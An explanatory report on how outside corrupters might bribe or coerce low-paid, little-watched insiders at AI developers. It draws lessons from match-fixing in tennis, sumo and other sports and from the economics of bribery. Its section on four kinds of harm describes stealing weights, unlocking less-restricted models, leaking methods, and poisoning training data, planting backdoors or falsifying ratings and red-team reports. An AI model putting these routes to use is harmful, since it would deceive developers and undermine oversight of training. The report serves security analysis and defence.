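# Low-level insiders as a route to compromising AI training and model weights

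## What is a low-level insider, and what could one damage at an AI developer?

An insider is anyone with authorized access to an organization's systems, data or premises, including contractors and the staff of outside suppliers. A low-level insider is an insider with low pay or status and little visibility at work. Their access is not necessarily limited, and a night-shift technician may hold keys that a vice-president lacks. Low-level insiders matter to security because an outsider (the "corrupter") who cannot break into an organization may still be able to pay, persuade or threaten someone who works there.

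Low-level insiders are a well-established concern in sport. Match-fixers arrange the result of a contest in advance, usually to win bets. Investigators of corruption in tennis and other sports have found that fixers often approach people who earn little and whom few others watch. AI developers also rely on many low-level workers, some of whom work for other companies. Whether those workers could do serious harm depends on how developers make a model and who takes part.

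### How developers make a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets its strength, and these numbers are the model's weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model.

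The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that overlap in practice. In the first, data collection, developers and data workers gather text, images and recordings, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. OpenAI reported in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, and four tokens make about three words). The data came from the public web, partners, users of OpenAI's products and other AI models. People choose the sources and design the filters, but staff could read only a tiny fraction of the data.

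The next stage is pre-training, which gives a model its broad knowledge. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Engineers start the run, monitor it and fix problems. Some developers own the chips, while others rent them from computing companies, so technicians employed by another firm may work close to the machines that hold the weights.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, and human labor matters most at this stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kinds of output they prefer. Developers commonly use these judgments to train a second model that predicts what people would prefer and then scores far more outputs than people could. One person's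 ratings can therefore affect answers that person never saw. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the human judge with an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

A data labeler writes, rates or checks examples used to train or test a model. Many labelers work for a vendor, an outside company that supplies the developer with labor, testing, computing or other services. OpenAI says that it and its vendors create training data, some of it with experienced professionals who produce examples of real office work. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Labelers range from casual workers to specialists, so the job title alone does not show that someone is low-level.

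The amount of human work may also be falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that synthetic data (examples generated by software) is making post-training less labor-intensive, and OpenAI used several of its earlier models to generate data for GPT-6 Astra. This would leave someone trying to corrupt workers with fewer people to approach. However, each remaining human judgment could have more influence if developers use a small human sample to steer or check the synthetic data.

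Developers alternate between post-training and testing. Some testers are red-teamers, hired to look for dangerous or faulty behavior before or after release. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of the two Claude models itself but also hired outside evaluators, whose findings contributed to its risk assessments and its decision to launch. A tester does not directly change the weights, but could use a false report to persuade a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

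Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests, and releases the product. Most users reach it over the internet without holding the weights, although some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. After release, developers study feedback and often fine-tune the model again. Little is known outside the companies about how many people work on each of these steps, or with what permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of public information about development as a main gap in the evidence.

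### Four kinds of harm

Discussions of AI security often run together four harms that call for different kinds of access.

One possible harm is that an insider copies the weights. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, studied this harm because the weights combine everything costly about a model, including the computing, the data and the improvements in technique. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief would avoid. To run a stolen model, the thief needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture (the model's basic layout), which the thief might work out from the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring no longer apply, and nobody can recover the copy. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most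 capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights, which for a leading model is terabytes and makes copying easier to notice or prevent. RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) grade how capable an attacker a developer's protection can withstand.

Someone can also gain unauthorized use of a model, or of a less restricted version of it, while the weights stay on the developer's systems. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos for people and organizations it has vetted. Someone who bribed an insider to approve a false application would get access to the more permissive model. Anthropic also describes a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, that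 exists during training. The developer can close any improper accounts it finds, but it cannot take back what the users have already learned or built.

An insider could also leak training methods, including the architecture, the source code, and the many small decisions about data and procedure that make one model better than another. This information is compact. RAND observed that an architecture can leave a company over a network or "in the mind of an engineer", and that far more people need to know it than need to read the weights. A competitor that learns the method must still pay for chips and data before it has a model, but it can apply what it learned to every model it builds afterwards.

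The fourth harm is altering what a model learns or how people judge it. In data poisoning, someone adds or changes training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The result may be a general fault, such as worse advice on one subject, or a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue. A labeler could also cause this kind of harm by rating bad answers as good, as could a red-teamer by leaving a failure out of a report. The insider takes no files, so an alarm for large data transfers would not go off, and the developer itself delivers the damaged model to its customers. RAND's study did not cover the integrity of models, and a developer could protect its weights very well while remaining vulnerable to this kind of tampering.

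The same low-level job can be harmless in one respect and dangerous in another. A labeler at a vendor may submit thousands of ratings but have no access to the weights, while a data-center technician may work a few feet from the weights but have no influence over the ratings. A junior employee on a developer's access team might be unable to influence ratings or reach the weights, yet still let the wrong person use a restricted model.

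### Who counts as an insider

Official definitions of an insider are now based on access rather than intent. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organizations on security, used to define an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. In May 2023 it changed the definition to cover any person who has, or once had, authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources. It did so partly for practical reasons, since people with no hostile purpose also cause losses, and organizations had no term under the old definition for everyone who might cause one. NPSA now reserves "insider threat" for an insider, or group of insiders, who intends to cause harm or is likely to.

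The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes the same approach. Its *Defining Insider Threats* gives examples of insiders that include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair persons, along with anyone the organization has given a computer or network access. By this standard, a cleaner with a badge to the server room and a labeler who logs in to a developer's rating tool from another country are both insiders. CISA calls threats from contractors and vendors "third-party threats." It defines "collusive threats" as those in which one or more insiders work with an outsider, often a criminal who has recruited them for fraud, espionage or the theft of intellectual property. A bribed employee of a labeling vendor would fit both categories.

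Both definitions include former staff, which matters more for some harms than for others. An engineer who resigns still remembers the training methods, but a labeler can no longer submit ratings once the vendor closes their account.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that governments should also treat AI models as insiders when the models have access to sensitive systems. The comparison is reasonable in terms of access, but software has no obvious counterpart to pay or status, and "low-level insider" usually means a person.

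### Why insiders do harm

A bribed insider acts for money or some other reward. A coerced insider acts under threat, perhaps of violence or exposure. In both cases a corrupter makes the first approach, and someone in debt may be vulnerable to either. An aggrieved insider wants revenge, and CISA traces many such cases to dismissal or a missed promotion or bonus. An ideologically motivated insider believes the act serves a cause, such as giving the public a model that a company keeps to itself. Aggrieved and ideological insiders can act alone, but they are also easier for a corrupter to persuade.

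Careless insiders intend no harm. CISA separates negligence, where a person knows the rules and ignores them, from accidents, such as sending a document to the wrong address. A hurried labeler who clicks through ratings without reading them may spoil training data just as a bribed one would, and a developer who sees only the ratings might struggle to tell the two apart. An outsider can also trick an insider who means no harm into helping. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA's September 2026 revision of its guide for organizations added material on the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

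*All About MICE*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, describes four motives that the CIA drew from its experience of recruiting agents: money, ideology, coercion or compromise, and ego. It adds that most recruits have more than one. CPNI's *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021), guidance from the predecessor of Britain's NPSA, reports that financial gain is the most common primary motive and that disgruntlement is also significant. This gives some support to a focus on bribery and suggests that poor treatment at work may make a bribe easier to accept, but it does not show that the people who took money were badly paid.

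### The three-part profile

The evidence from sport suggests the hypothesis that people trying to corrupt AI company staff prefer those who combine low pay, low visibility and outsized influence. Low pay should make a given bribe more tempting. Low visibility should reduce the risk of discovery, because few people check the person's work or would notice a change in their conduct. The bribe is useful only if the person has outsized influence, so that one act can affect a result worth far more than their wages.

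According to NPSA, recruiting an insider becomes more attractive as organizations improve their physical and computer defenses. This is a reason to expect more approaches to insiders in general, but it applies to both senior and junior staff, so it does not by itself favor the hypothesis.

People with low status can have wide access. Pistillo and colleagues list well-known American cases, including three people who did not hold high office. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst deployed in Iraq, had access to classified files and passed reports and diplomatic cables to online outlets. Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency. Harold Martin, an information technology specialist at a defense contractor, kept highly classified material at home and in a car. But the list also includes Robert Hanssen, a senior official at the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and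 Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who both spied for foreign governments. And no corrupter is known to have paid Manning or Snowden, so the cases don't show whether a corrupter would choose a junior or a senior person.

Counting cases will not easily show whether corrupters prefer junior workers. Organizations usually have many more junior workers than senior ones, so junior workers could make up most of the known offenders even if corrupters had no preference. Investigators may also catch clumsy, cheap schemes more often than careful ones, which would distort the count. A fair test would compare how often corrupters approach each group relative to its size, and would count approaches separately from acceptances.

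Influence is the hardest of the three parts to carry over from sport to AI. A tennis player can lose a set without anyone's help, but a labeler's rating is one of many, and the developer may average, check or discard it before it reaches the model.

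## Whom do match-fixers approach?

Tennis is the closest to a fair test of whether corrupters prefer badly paid, little-watched people, because some of the evidence covers approaches as well as convictions. Its governing bodies commissioned a long independent inquiry, and Belgian police seized the phones of one of the sport's busiest fixers. The evidence from other sports is mainly individual cases, several involving people who were neither poor nor obscure.

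### The tennis review

In 2016 the four bodies that run international professional tennis appointed a three-member panel to examine betting corruption. The panel's report, *Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis* (Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin, 2018), drew on interviews with about 115 players, more than 3,200 replies to an anonymous player survey, statements from officials and betting companies, and the database of the Tennis Integrity Unit, which then policed the sport. The panel judged corruption a very significant problem in the lower tiers but found no widespread problem at the top.

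They put the imbalance between prize money and costs first among the causes. About 14,000 people nominally play tennis for a living, but only the top 250 to 350 earn enough to break even. In 2014 the International Tennis Federation (ITF), which runs the lowest tier, calculated the break-even rank, excluding the cost of a coach, as 336 for men and 253 for women. A year of competition without a coach cost men $38,800 and women $40,180 on average. The winner of a singles title in the lowest tier seldom received more than $4,000, so a player there would need about ten titles a year to cover the costs. On the main men's tour, a first-round loser typically earned over $10,000.

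The integrity unit's database holds alerts about particular matches. Most come from bookmakers, who send them when betting looks abnormal, for example when someone keeps staking large sums on an underdog even though the odds have worsened. Players, spectators and journalists also send in tips. An alert alone is weak evidence of a fix, because the bookmaker may have set the odds badly. Many fixes also produce no alert.

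The lowest tier produced more alerts than any other, but it also holds most of the matches. Dividing the alerts that Lewis and colleagues counted by the number of matches open to betting changes the order:

| Level, men and women, 2013–2017 | Alerts | Matches open to betting | Alerts per 1,000 matches | Bookmakers' alerts per 1,000 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Slams | 29 | 11,768 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
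| Main tours | 133 | 41,732 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Middle tier | 380 | 74,748 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Lowest tier | 646 | 276,523 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Per match, the lowest tier had the fewest alerts. Counting only bookmakers' alerts, it had more than the two top levels but far fewer than the middle tier, whose players mostly rank between about 150 and 350. Those players are close to breaking even, and thousands of players ranked below them have less money. Perhaps people bet more on middle-tier matches, so a fixer could win more for each player he paid. The gap later closed in the men's game. For 2018 the panel projected alerts on 0.72% of men's matches in the lowest tier and 0.67% in the middle tier.

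Pay also doesn't easily explain why men's matches drew more alerts than women's. Fewer women than men broke even, and women's costs were slightly higher, yet in 2017 the unit received one alert for every 165 men's matches and only one for every 557 women's. Fixers may have approached fewer women, women may have refused more often, or bettors may have been less interested in women's matches.

The survey could pick up fixes that no bookmaker noticed. Some 14.5% of respondents (464 players, according to a BBC report carried by RNZ) said they had first-hand knowledge of match-fixing, which the panel defined to include fixing a single point. Of the men with such knowledge, who could name more than one level, 75% had seen or experienced fixing in the lowest tier, 32% in the middle tier, 15% on the main tour and 11% at a Grand Slam. But over 80% of all respondents played mainly in the lowest tier,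 so they would have known mostly about fixing there.

Several people may know about the same fix, so 14.5% is not the share of players who fixed matches or whom a fixer approached. The panel emailed more than 20,000 players, and those who answered may differ from those who did not. Corrupt players had a reason to ignore the survey, while players who had never encountered corruption may have thought it a waste of time.

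The interviews are more direct evidence of approaches. Several players told the panel that someone had asked them to manipulate a match, usually at a lower-tier tournament with little security. Their accounts agree with the panel's conclusion, but they don't show how the rate of approaches differs between levels.

### Why one person is enough

A singles player can lose on purpose without an accomplice. According to Lewis and colleagues, a small drop in effort can decide a point, and an observer can rarely tell it from a bad day. Players also lose on purpose for reasons unrelated to betting, such as to rest or to reach a more lucrative tournament in time. This practice is called tanking. A corrupt player can use it as an innocent-looking excuse, and a player who already intends to lose gives up little by taking money for it.

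Spot-fixing requires even less of the player, who agrees to lose one set, game or point while the fixer bets on that part alone. The player can still win the match and keep the prize money and ranking points, and the opponent need not know about the fix.

Outsiders can also approach players easily at lower-tier tournaments, with few witnesses. Most of these tournaments take place at small venues with hardly any spectators, often with a single umpire. Players wait within earshot of people without passes.

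Poor, unobserved players are of no use to a fixer unless someone will take bets on their matches. In 2012 the ITF began supplying live scores from its tournaments to a data company, Sportradar, which passed them to bookmakers. Bookmakers could then offer bets during about 40,000 lowest-tier matches in 2013 and more than 60,000 in 2016. Alerts from that tier rose from three in 2012 to 240 in 2016. Some of the increase must come from better visibility, because bookmakers can flag only the matches on which they take bets. But the players were also poor before 2012, and the panel saw little evidence of widespread betting on their matches, or of fixing, in those years. The sale of scores gave outsiders a way to profit from corrupting the players.

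### The Sargsyan ring

Grigor Sargsyan was a law student in Brussels with no background in professional tennis when he began fixing matches in 2014. By his arrest four years later, he had recruited more than 180 professional players on five continents, according to *The maestro*, a Washington Post investigation based on police files, interviews with Sargsyan and his players, and more than 30,000 text messages.

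Sargsyan chose tennis because he had noticed that its lower-ranked players earned little. At his first tournament, in a small Belgian city, he looked for someone from Latin America or North Africa, assuming that those players would be the neediest. One agreed to lose a set 6-0. Sargsyan won nearly $4,000 on a bet of about $350 and paid the player about $600. Later, when he learned that a player had a rich father, he stopped trying to recruit that player.

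Kevin Sieff, who reported the investigation, gave the usual prices in a radio interview, WHQR's *Over 180 professional tennis players participated in a global match-fixing ring*. Some players made $2,000 or $3,000 for losing a set, at a level where winning a tournament might pay $2,000. Sargsyan offered a player trying to break into the top 200 €1,000 to lose her first service game, or €1,200 to lose her second. Dagmara Baskova, a Slovak player with a knee injury and no money for surgery, told The Washington Post that she received $10,000 for one fix and $50,000 in all.

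Karim Hossam, once the best professional player in Africa, was short of money because his father had cancer and the family business was failing. He agreed to lose a set for $2,500. He recalled that Sargsyan paid more to better-ranked players, since bettors expected them to win. Sargsyan therefore wanted players who needed money and whose defeat would pay well.

Most of his later recruits came through people they already trusted. A Moroccan player had passed on Hossam's number, and Hossam then brought in his own younger brother. A coach found 34 players and earned at least $90,000 in commission. This pattern persists elsewhere in the sport. *ITIA Bans Serbian Tennis Player for 24 Years* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Stefan Milićević was suspended until 2050 for fixing matches and recruiting other players. Once a ring exists, a person's chance of being approached may depend as much on their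 friends as on their income.

Slashdot's *Cheating in Tennis*, a summary of the second part of the Post's investigation, describes how Belgium's gambling commission helped expose the ring by alerting federal prosecutors to odd bets on obscure matches. The bettors staked only a few hundred euros at a time, but they kept winning against long odds. Police tapped their phones and heard them taking instructions about which scores to back. The police eventually identified 1,671 betting accounts across Europe.

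Meanwhile, tennis investigators had received a tip about an Egyptian player and taken his phone, which professional players must hand over under their contracts. In it they found a contact for a fixer in Brussels. They called the Belgian police and learned that a case was already open. Police arrested Sargsyan in June 2018, and a court later sentenced him to five years in prison for fraud, money laundering and leading a criminal organization.

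The seized messages are better evidence than a list of convicted players because they show whom the fixer chose, including players nobody had suspected. But they come from one man, who had decided from the start to target players with little money. A fixer with more money and better connections might have chosen differently.

### Umpires who entered false scores

At many tournaments the chair umpire enters each point into a handheld device, which sends the score straight to the betting markets. A corrupt umpire can call the correct score aloud and enter a different one. The players do nothing wrong and the match result doesn't change, but the fixer gets paid for a losing bet on a point or game.

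In *Decision on Liability and Sanction*, Mulcahy (2022) ruled on charges of this kind against three Tunisian umpires. The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which had replaced the integrity unit, brought the charges. Its best evidence came from the umpires' devices, which had recorded sound since about the end of 2018. In one game, the recording captured the umpire awarding the game to a player, but the data from his device showed three further points, each lasting one second. He had also entered another umpire's name at a time when bookmakers had stopped taking bets on his own matches.

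Mulcahy rejected charges that rested on betting patterns without such a discrepancy. A bettor won all ten bets on one pair of 2016 matches, at combined odds of almost 82,000 to 1, but no recording existed and she found the charges unproven. Investigators never found any payment to the umpires. Their bans ranged from seven to 20 years, according to the Associated Press' *Tennis umpire loses appeal against 7-year ban for false match scores*.

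The ITIA has punished several other umpires for similar conduct:

- Pavel Atanasov of Bulgaria received a life ban and a $10,000 fine for 21 breaches between 2019 and 2023, according to ITIA's *Bulgarian tennis official Pavel Atanasov banned for life*.
- Fabián Carrero of the Dominican Republic received a life ban for false scores in eight lowest-tier matches in 2019, as ITIA's *Fabian Carrero life ban* records.
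- Daniel Zeferino of Portugal admitted entering false scores at a lowest-tier event in 2020. ITIA's *Chair umpire banned for life* announced his punishment.
- Lorenzo Chiurazzi of Italy had delayed scores as well as falsifying them. ITIA's *Lorenzo Chiurazzi banned* gives his ban as seven and a half years.
- Heriberto Morales Churata of Bolivia received six years for false scores in 2021 and 2022, according to ITIA's *Heriberto Morales Churata banned*.

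Associated Press' *Tennis umpire banned for life for manipulating scores and gambling* (2024) reports that Atanasov told investigators he earned less than $100 a day at low-level events. If that was typical, these umpires fit all three parts of the profile: they earned little, few people watched them, and each controlled the only official record that bookmakers used to settle bets. People who rate or test AI models are more like these umpires than like players, because they report on the performance of someone or something else.

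### Football and basketball

Football referees have some of the same power. In 2005 a Berlin court sentenced Robert Hoyzer, a referee in his mid-twenties who worked below Germany's top division, to two years and five months in prison for fixing matches. A gambler had given him about €67,000 and a television. In the best-known match, a cup tie in 2004, Hoyzer awarded two doubtful penalties to Paderborn, a third-division club, and sent off a player from its first-division opponent, Hamburg. Paderborn won 4–2. Hoyzer could tilt a match on his own, but he had to do it in front of a crowd, and fellow referees reported their suspicions to the German football association.

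The Turkish referee scandal of 2025 was larger but is weaker evidence about fixers. In October the Turkish Football Federation announced that 371 of the 571 referees and assistants in its professional leagues had betting accounts and that 152 were actively gambling. Only 22 of the 152 worked at the top level, and the federation soon suspended 149 of them for eight to 12 months. Betting breaks the rules even without any fixing, so these figures do not show how many officials a fixer had approached. They do suggest that many might have had gambling debts or contacts that a corrupter could use.

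Basketball teams have only five players on the court, so one or two can change the score considerably. In point-shaving, a player makes sure that the team does worse than the margin of victory bookmakers predicted, which need not mean losing a game it would otherwise have won. In January 2026 federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged 26 people over a scheme that allegedly involved more than 39 players on more than 17 American college teams. According to the indictment, the bribes usually ran from $10,000 to $30,000 a game, and the fixers looked for players to whom that much would make a real difference compared with their legitimate earnings. If prosecutors are right, these fixers chose players by income much as Sargsyan did, though college games draw far larger audiences than lower-tier tennis.

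The professional cases are more mixed. Jontay Porter, a fringe player for the Toronto Raptors, pleaded guilty in 2024 to a conspiracy in which he left games early so that bets on him to post low statistics would win. He had large gambling debts, and his associates pressed him to clear them this way. In October 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn accused Terry Rozier of telling a friend in advance that he would leave a 2023 game early. Rozier, who pleaded not guilty, was earning more than $20 million a year.

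### Well-paid offenders

Tim Donaghy had refereed in the National Basketball Association (NBA) for 13 seasons and earned well over $200,000 a year when the scandal over his betting broke in 2007. He had bet on games, including some he refereed, and passed tips to gamblers, who at first paid him $2,000 for each correct one. He pleaded guilty to two federal charges and received 15 months in prison. The NBA's own inquiry found no proof that he had deliberately made wrong calls, a conclusion that journalists later disputed. Either way, he sold inside information about a closely watched competition for sums that were small compared with his salary. He was a compulsive gambler, and his gambling left him needing money despite that salary.

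Hansie Cronje was captain of South Africa's cricket team and one of the most admired people in the country. In 2000 he admitted to a public inquiry that he had taken more than $100,000 from bookmakers and gamblers over several years, and his national board banned him for life. He was a senior insider, useful to bookmakers because a captain knows the team's plans, makes decisions during play and can influence other players.

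Cronje also recruited teammates. Before a match in India, he offered two less established players, Herschelle Gibbs and Henry Williams, $15,000 each to play badly. Both agreed, though neither carried it out. The corrupters had approached the most senior person in the team, who then approached people below him, so an organization that watched only its junior staff would have missed the first approach.

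These cases show that good pay and public attention do not guarantee that someone will refuse a bribe. They do not show that well-paid people are as likely as others to accept one, because nobody knows how many refused. The cases also suggest that a manager cannot tell from salary alone who needs money. Donaghy and Porter gambled, and Hossam had a sick father.

### Do investigators mostly catch cheap fixes?

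Nearly all of the 35 players the tennis authorities successfully prosecuted between 2009 and early 2018 ranked outside the top 500. This gives the hypothesis little support, because the top 500 men and top 500 women together make up only about 7% of the roughly 14,000 nominal professionals. If investigators had picked names at random, nearly all would also have ranked outside the top 500.

Expensive fixes may escape detection more often than cheap ones. A bet of a given size stands out more on an obscure match, where few other people are betting, than on a Grand Slam final. Sargsyan kept his bettors' stakes small for this reason. Chance also played a large part in exposing the well-paid offenders. The FBI came across Donaghy while investigating a New York crime family, and police in Delhi overheard Cronje on a phone they had tapped for another case.

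Some cheap fixes were also careless. Hossam once walked up to the fence during his brother's match to ask him whether he would lose the second set, and texted Sargsyan about it. Investigators later used the conversation and the texts as evidence.

On the other hand, Lewis and colleagues argued that breaches in the lowest tier were less likely to come to light, because hardly anyone was there to see them. Their data support this. Between 2013 and 2017, tips from players, the public and the media accounted for 61% of alerts on the main tours but only 16% in the lowest tier, where most alerts came from bookmakers. The integrity unit could not keep up even with the suspects it had. In June 2018, there were 138 players it wanted to interview but had not yet reached.

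Sargsyan's ring gives a rough idea of how many low-level offenders go unpunished even after the police have read the fixer's messages. His network included more than 180 players. By April 2025 the authorities had punished just over 30 of them for links to him, according to Associated Press' *5 low-ranked French tennis players receive bans* (2025). So there are probably many undetected fixes at both ends of the sport, and we can't tell from the known cases which end has more.

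Refused offers are even harder to count. Novak Djokovic, one of the most successful players in history, has described an offer of $200,000 to throw his opening match at a Russian tournament. The public knows about that approach only because he mentioned it. In the panel's survey, 35% of the players with first-hand knowledge of corruption said players never or rarely report it to the integrity unit, and fewer than 6% said players usually or always do.

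## Why are poorly paid, unwatched people cheap to corrupt?

Economists can estimate how large a bribe must be before accepting it makes financial sense, even though nobody can count the bribes that people refused. Becker and Stigler developed the method in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) for police officers, inspectors and others who enforce rules.

### The smallest acceptable bribe

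In a simplified version of their model, a person accepts a bribe B when

B > p(L + S) + m

Here p is the chance that the person is caught and punished for taking the bribe. L is the earnings they would then lose, and S is the cost of any other penalties, such as a fine or prison. The moral cost, m, is the money needed to overcome their reluctance to do wrong.

Suppose two people would each lose two years' pay if punished. One earns $22,620 a year, about what some American data labelers make, and the other earns $500,000. The table gives p × L for each at different chances of punishment.

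| Chance of punishment (p) | p × L at $22,620 a year | p × L at $500,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about $450 | $10,000 |
| 5% | about $2,260 | $50,000 |
| 10% | about $4,520 | $100,000 |
| 20% | about $9,050 | $200,000 |

These are not market prices. The percentages and the two years are only illustrative, and the table leaves out S and m.

Doubling p raises p × L as much as doubling L does, but it also doubles p × S, so better detection deters more than higher pay when the other penalties are heavy. A highly paid person whom almost nobody watches (p of 1%) is about as cheap to corrupt as a poorly paid person under close supervision (p of 20%). This may help explain well-paid offenders such as Tim Donaghy, because few people could notice him passing tips to gamblers, even though millions could watch him referee.

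Penalties and conscience reduce the ratio between the two people's smallest acceptable bribes. If both people also face penalties equivalent to $100,000 and have a moral cost of $10,000, then at a p of 5% those bribes are about $17,300 and $65,000. The better-paid person's bribe is now less than four times as large, compared with 22 times when only earnings were at stake.

L also depends on how much better the job is than the next one the person could get, not just on salary, as Aidt explains in *Economic Analysis of Corruption*. A labeler who could find similar work within a month would lose less than $1,900, and 5% of that is under $100. A tennis player who spends more on travel than he wins might even save money if he were out of the sport, though he would give up the hope of a better career. An engineer earning $500,000 also has little to lose if a rival would hire them next week at the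 same salary, unless the rival learns of the bribe.

The inequality also ignores the possibility that the taker may have to give up the bribe. In *Corruption Lecture*, Olken sets out the algebra for someone who keeps the bribe only if it goes undetected. Without S and m, the smallest acceptable bribe is then L × p/(1 − p). At a p of 5%, this raises the labeler's figure only from about $2,260 to $2,380. At 50% it doubles the figure, so the simple version is accurate only when detection is unlikely.

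Olken also considers what happens if p depends on how many colleagues are corrupt, perhaps because corrupt people do not report each other. In his example, p is the share of staff who are honest. To tempt someone, a bribe must be worth nine times L if a tenth of the staff are corrupt, but only a ninth of L if nine tenths are. *Conditional Corruption* (2008) adds that people feel less guilt when corruption is common around them, which would lower m as well. Two workplaces with the same pay and rules could therefore have very different amounts of corruption.

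### What the corrupter can afford

In Aidt's example, a firm bribes a tax collector to hide its profits. The firm will pay no more than the tax it avoids, minus the penalty it risks, and part of what it pays goes toward keeping the bribe secret. A favor is worth more from someone with more influence, so a corrupter may sensibly pay $50,000 to someone who can decide an outcome alone and nothing to someone whose work others will check.

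Bribing many people instead of one raises the risk that someone will report the offer. At the figures above, 22 labelers would cost about as much as one engineer. If each labeler has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them will is 68%. Recruiting through friends, as Grigor Sargsyan did in tennis, is one way to lower that chance.

The corrupter also has to trust the insider, because no court will enforce the deal. Lambsdorff, in *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement*, proposes that governments could exploit this weakness, for example by punishing people only mildly for taking a bribe paid in advance, which leaves them freer to take the money and do nothing in return. Someone who bribes a tennis player can tell from the score whether the player kept the bargain, but someone who pays for a false rating of an AI model may never see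 the rating, and so has reason to offer less.

### Rigged bouts in sumo

In *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt looked for corruption in sumo, where the suspected buyers were other wrestlers. They had results for nearly every official bout in the top ranks from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts among 281 wrestlers.

Each wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament. Those with eight or more wins rise in the rankings and the rest fall, so the eighth win is worth about 11 places, while any other win is worth about three. Duggan and Levitt valued a place at roughly $3,000 a year. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses has about $33,000 at stake, while an opponent who already has eight wins gives up only about $10,000 by losing. Both can come out ahead if the first wrestler pays the second to lose.

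If every bout were an even contest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual shares were 12.2% and 26.0%. Wrestlers who needed a win on the last day to avoid a losing record won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points the day before the last, and there was none four days before the end.

Two other findings point to rigging rather than wrestlers simply trying harder when they need to win. When the same pair next met, the winner of the crucial bout won about eight percentage points less often than expected. The effect was gone by the meeting after that, as though he had repaid a debt. Two former wrestlers had also publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the men named as corrupt met, the one who needed the win had an advantage of 26 percentage points. Bouts involving a man named as clean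 showed no significant advantage.

The excess wins disappeared in the three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of match-rigging. Neither the pay nor the value of an eighth win had changed, so the most likely explanation is that wrestlers thought they were more likely to be exposed. Three tournaments is a small sample, though, and the publicity may also have made wrestlers more ashamed to cheat or less sure that their partners would keep quiet.

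The study gives less support to the idea that low pay causes corruption. The wrestler ranked fortieth earned about $170,000 a year, while the one ranked seventieth, just below the salaried ranks, earned about $15,000. Hori and Iwamoto's *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo* extended the data to 2012 and included these low-paid trainees. A trainee has only seven bouts in a tournament, and his fourth win matters to him much as the eighth does to a salaried wrestler. Yet the paper found no sign of rigging among trainees in any period. Trainees had no money to buy a win and were unlikely to meet the same opponent soon enough to return the favor. Their opponents also usually had the same record and needed the win just as much. So people can be poor and obscure without being corrupt if nobody around them has the means to pay, as gamblers did in tennis.

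Hori and Iwamoto also found that rigging declined. Among wrestlers in the salaried ranks below the stars, the last-day excess fell from 27 points before 2000 to 11 points afterwards. In 2011 police found text messages arranging fixes, and sumo's governing association sanctioned 23 people. Hori and Iwamoto did not detect rigging after that, but they had only eight later tournaments to study. Their last-day estimate for those tournaments was still seven points, and the margin of error was wide enough that the true figure could have been as high as before the scandal.

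### Motives other than money

In principle, m can stand for every motive other than money, but then it may outweigh everything else in the inequality. It can also be negative, since an ideological or aggrieved insider might leak a model without being paid. Loyalty can deter an insider from betraying colleagues, but it can also make betrayal easier if a friend is already taking bribes.

The motives of spies can change a great deal over time. Washingtonian magazine reported on a study that found 74% of American spies in the 1980s acted solely for money, compared with only one of the 37 people caught spying inside the United States since 1990. According to History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*, loyalty to another country was the only or main motive in about half of the cases since 1990. Some of those spies may also have taken money, and the figures cover only people who were caught. But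 a government that wants a model's weights can appeal to loyalties that a gambler cannot, and it may find a well-paid engineer with family abroad more promising than a poorly paid technician.

Coercion is also on the MICE list of motives. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko rather than to the CIA. Levchenko was a KGB officer who defected in 1979. A threat adds T, the harm a person expects to suffer for refusing, so the condition becomes B + T > p(L + S) + m. When T is large enough, the corrupter doesn't need to pay anything.

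Debt changes how much a sum of money is worth to someone. In Aidt's version of the model, people care only about average gains and losses, so a guaranteed $10,000 is worth the same as a one-in-ten chance of $100,000. But someone who needs $10,000 this week for an operation or to pay off a violent lender would value the guaranteed money far more. Jontay Porter's gambling debts may have had this effect on him.

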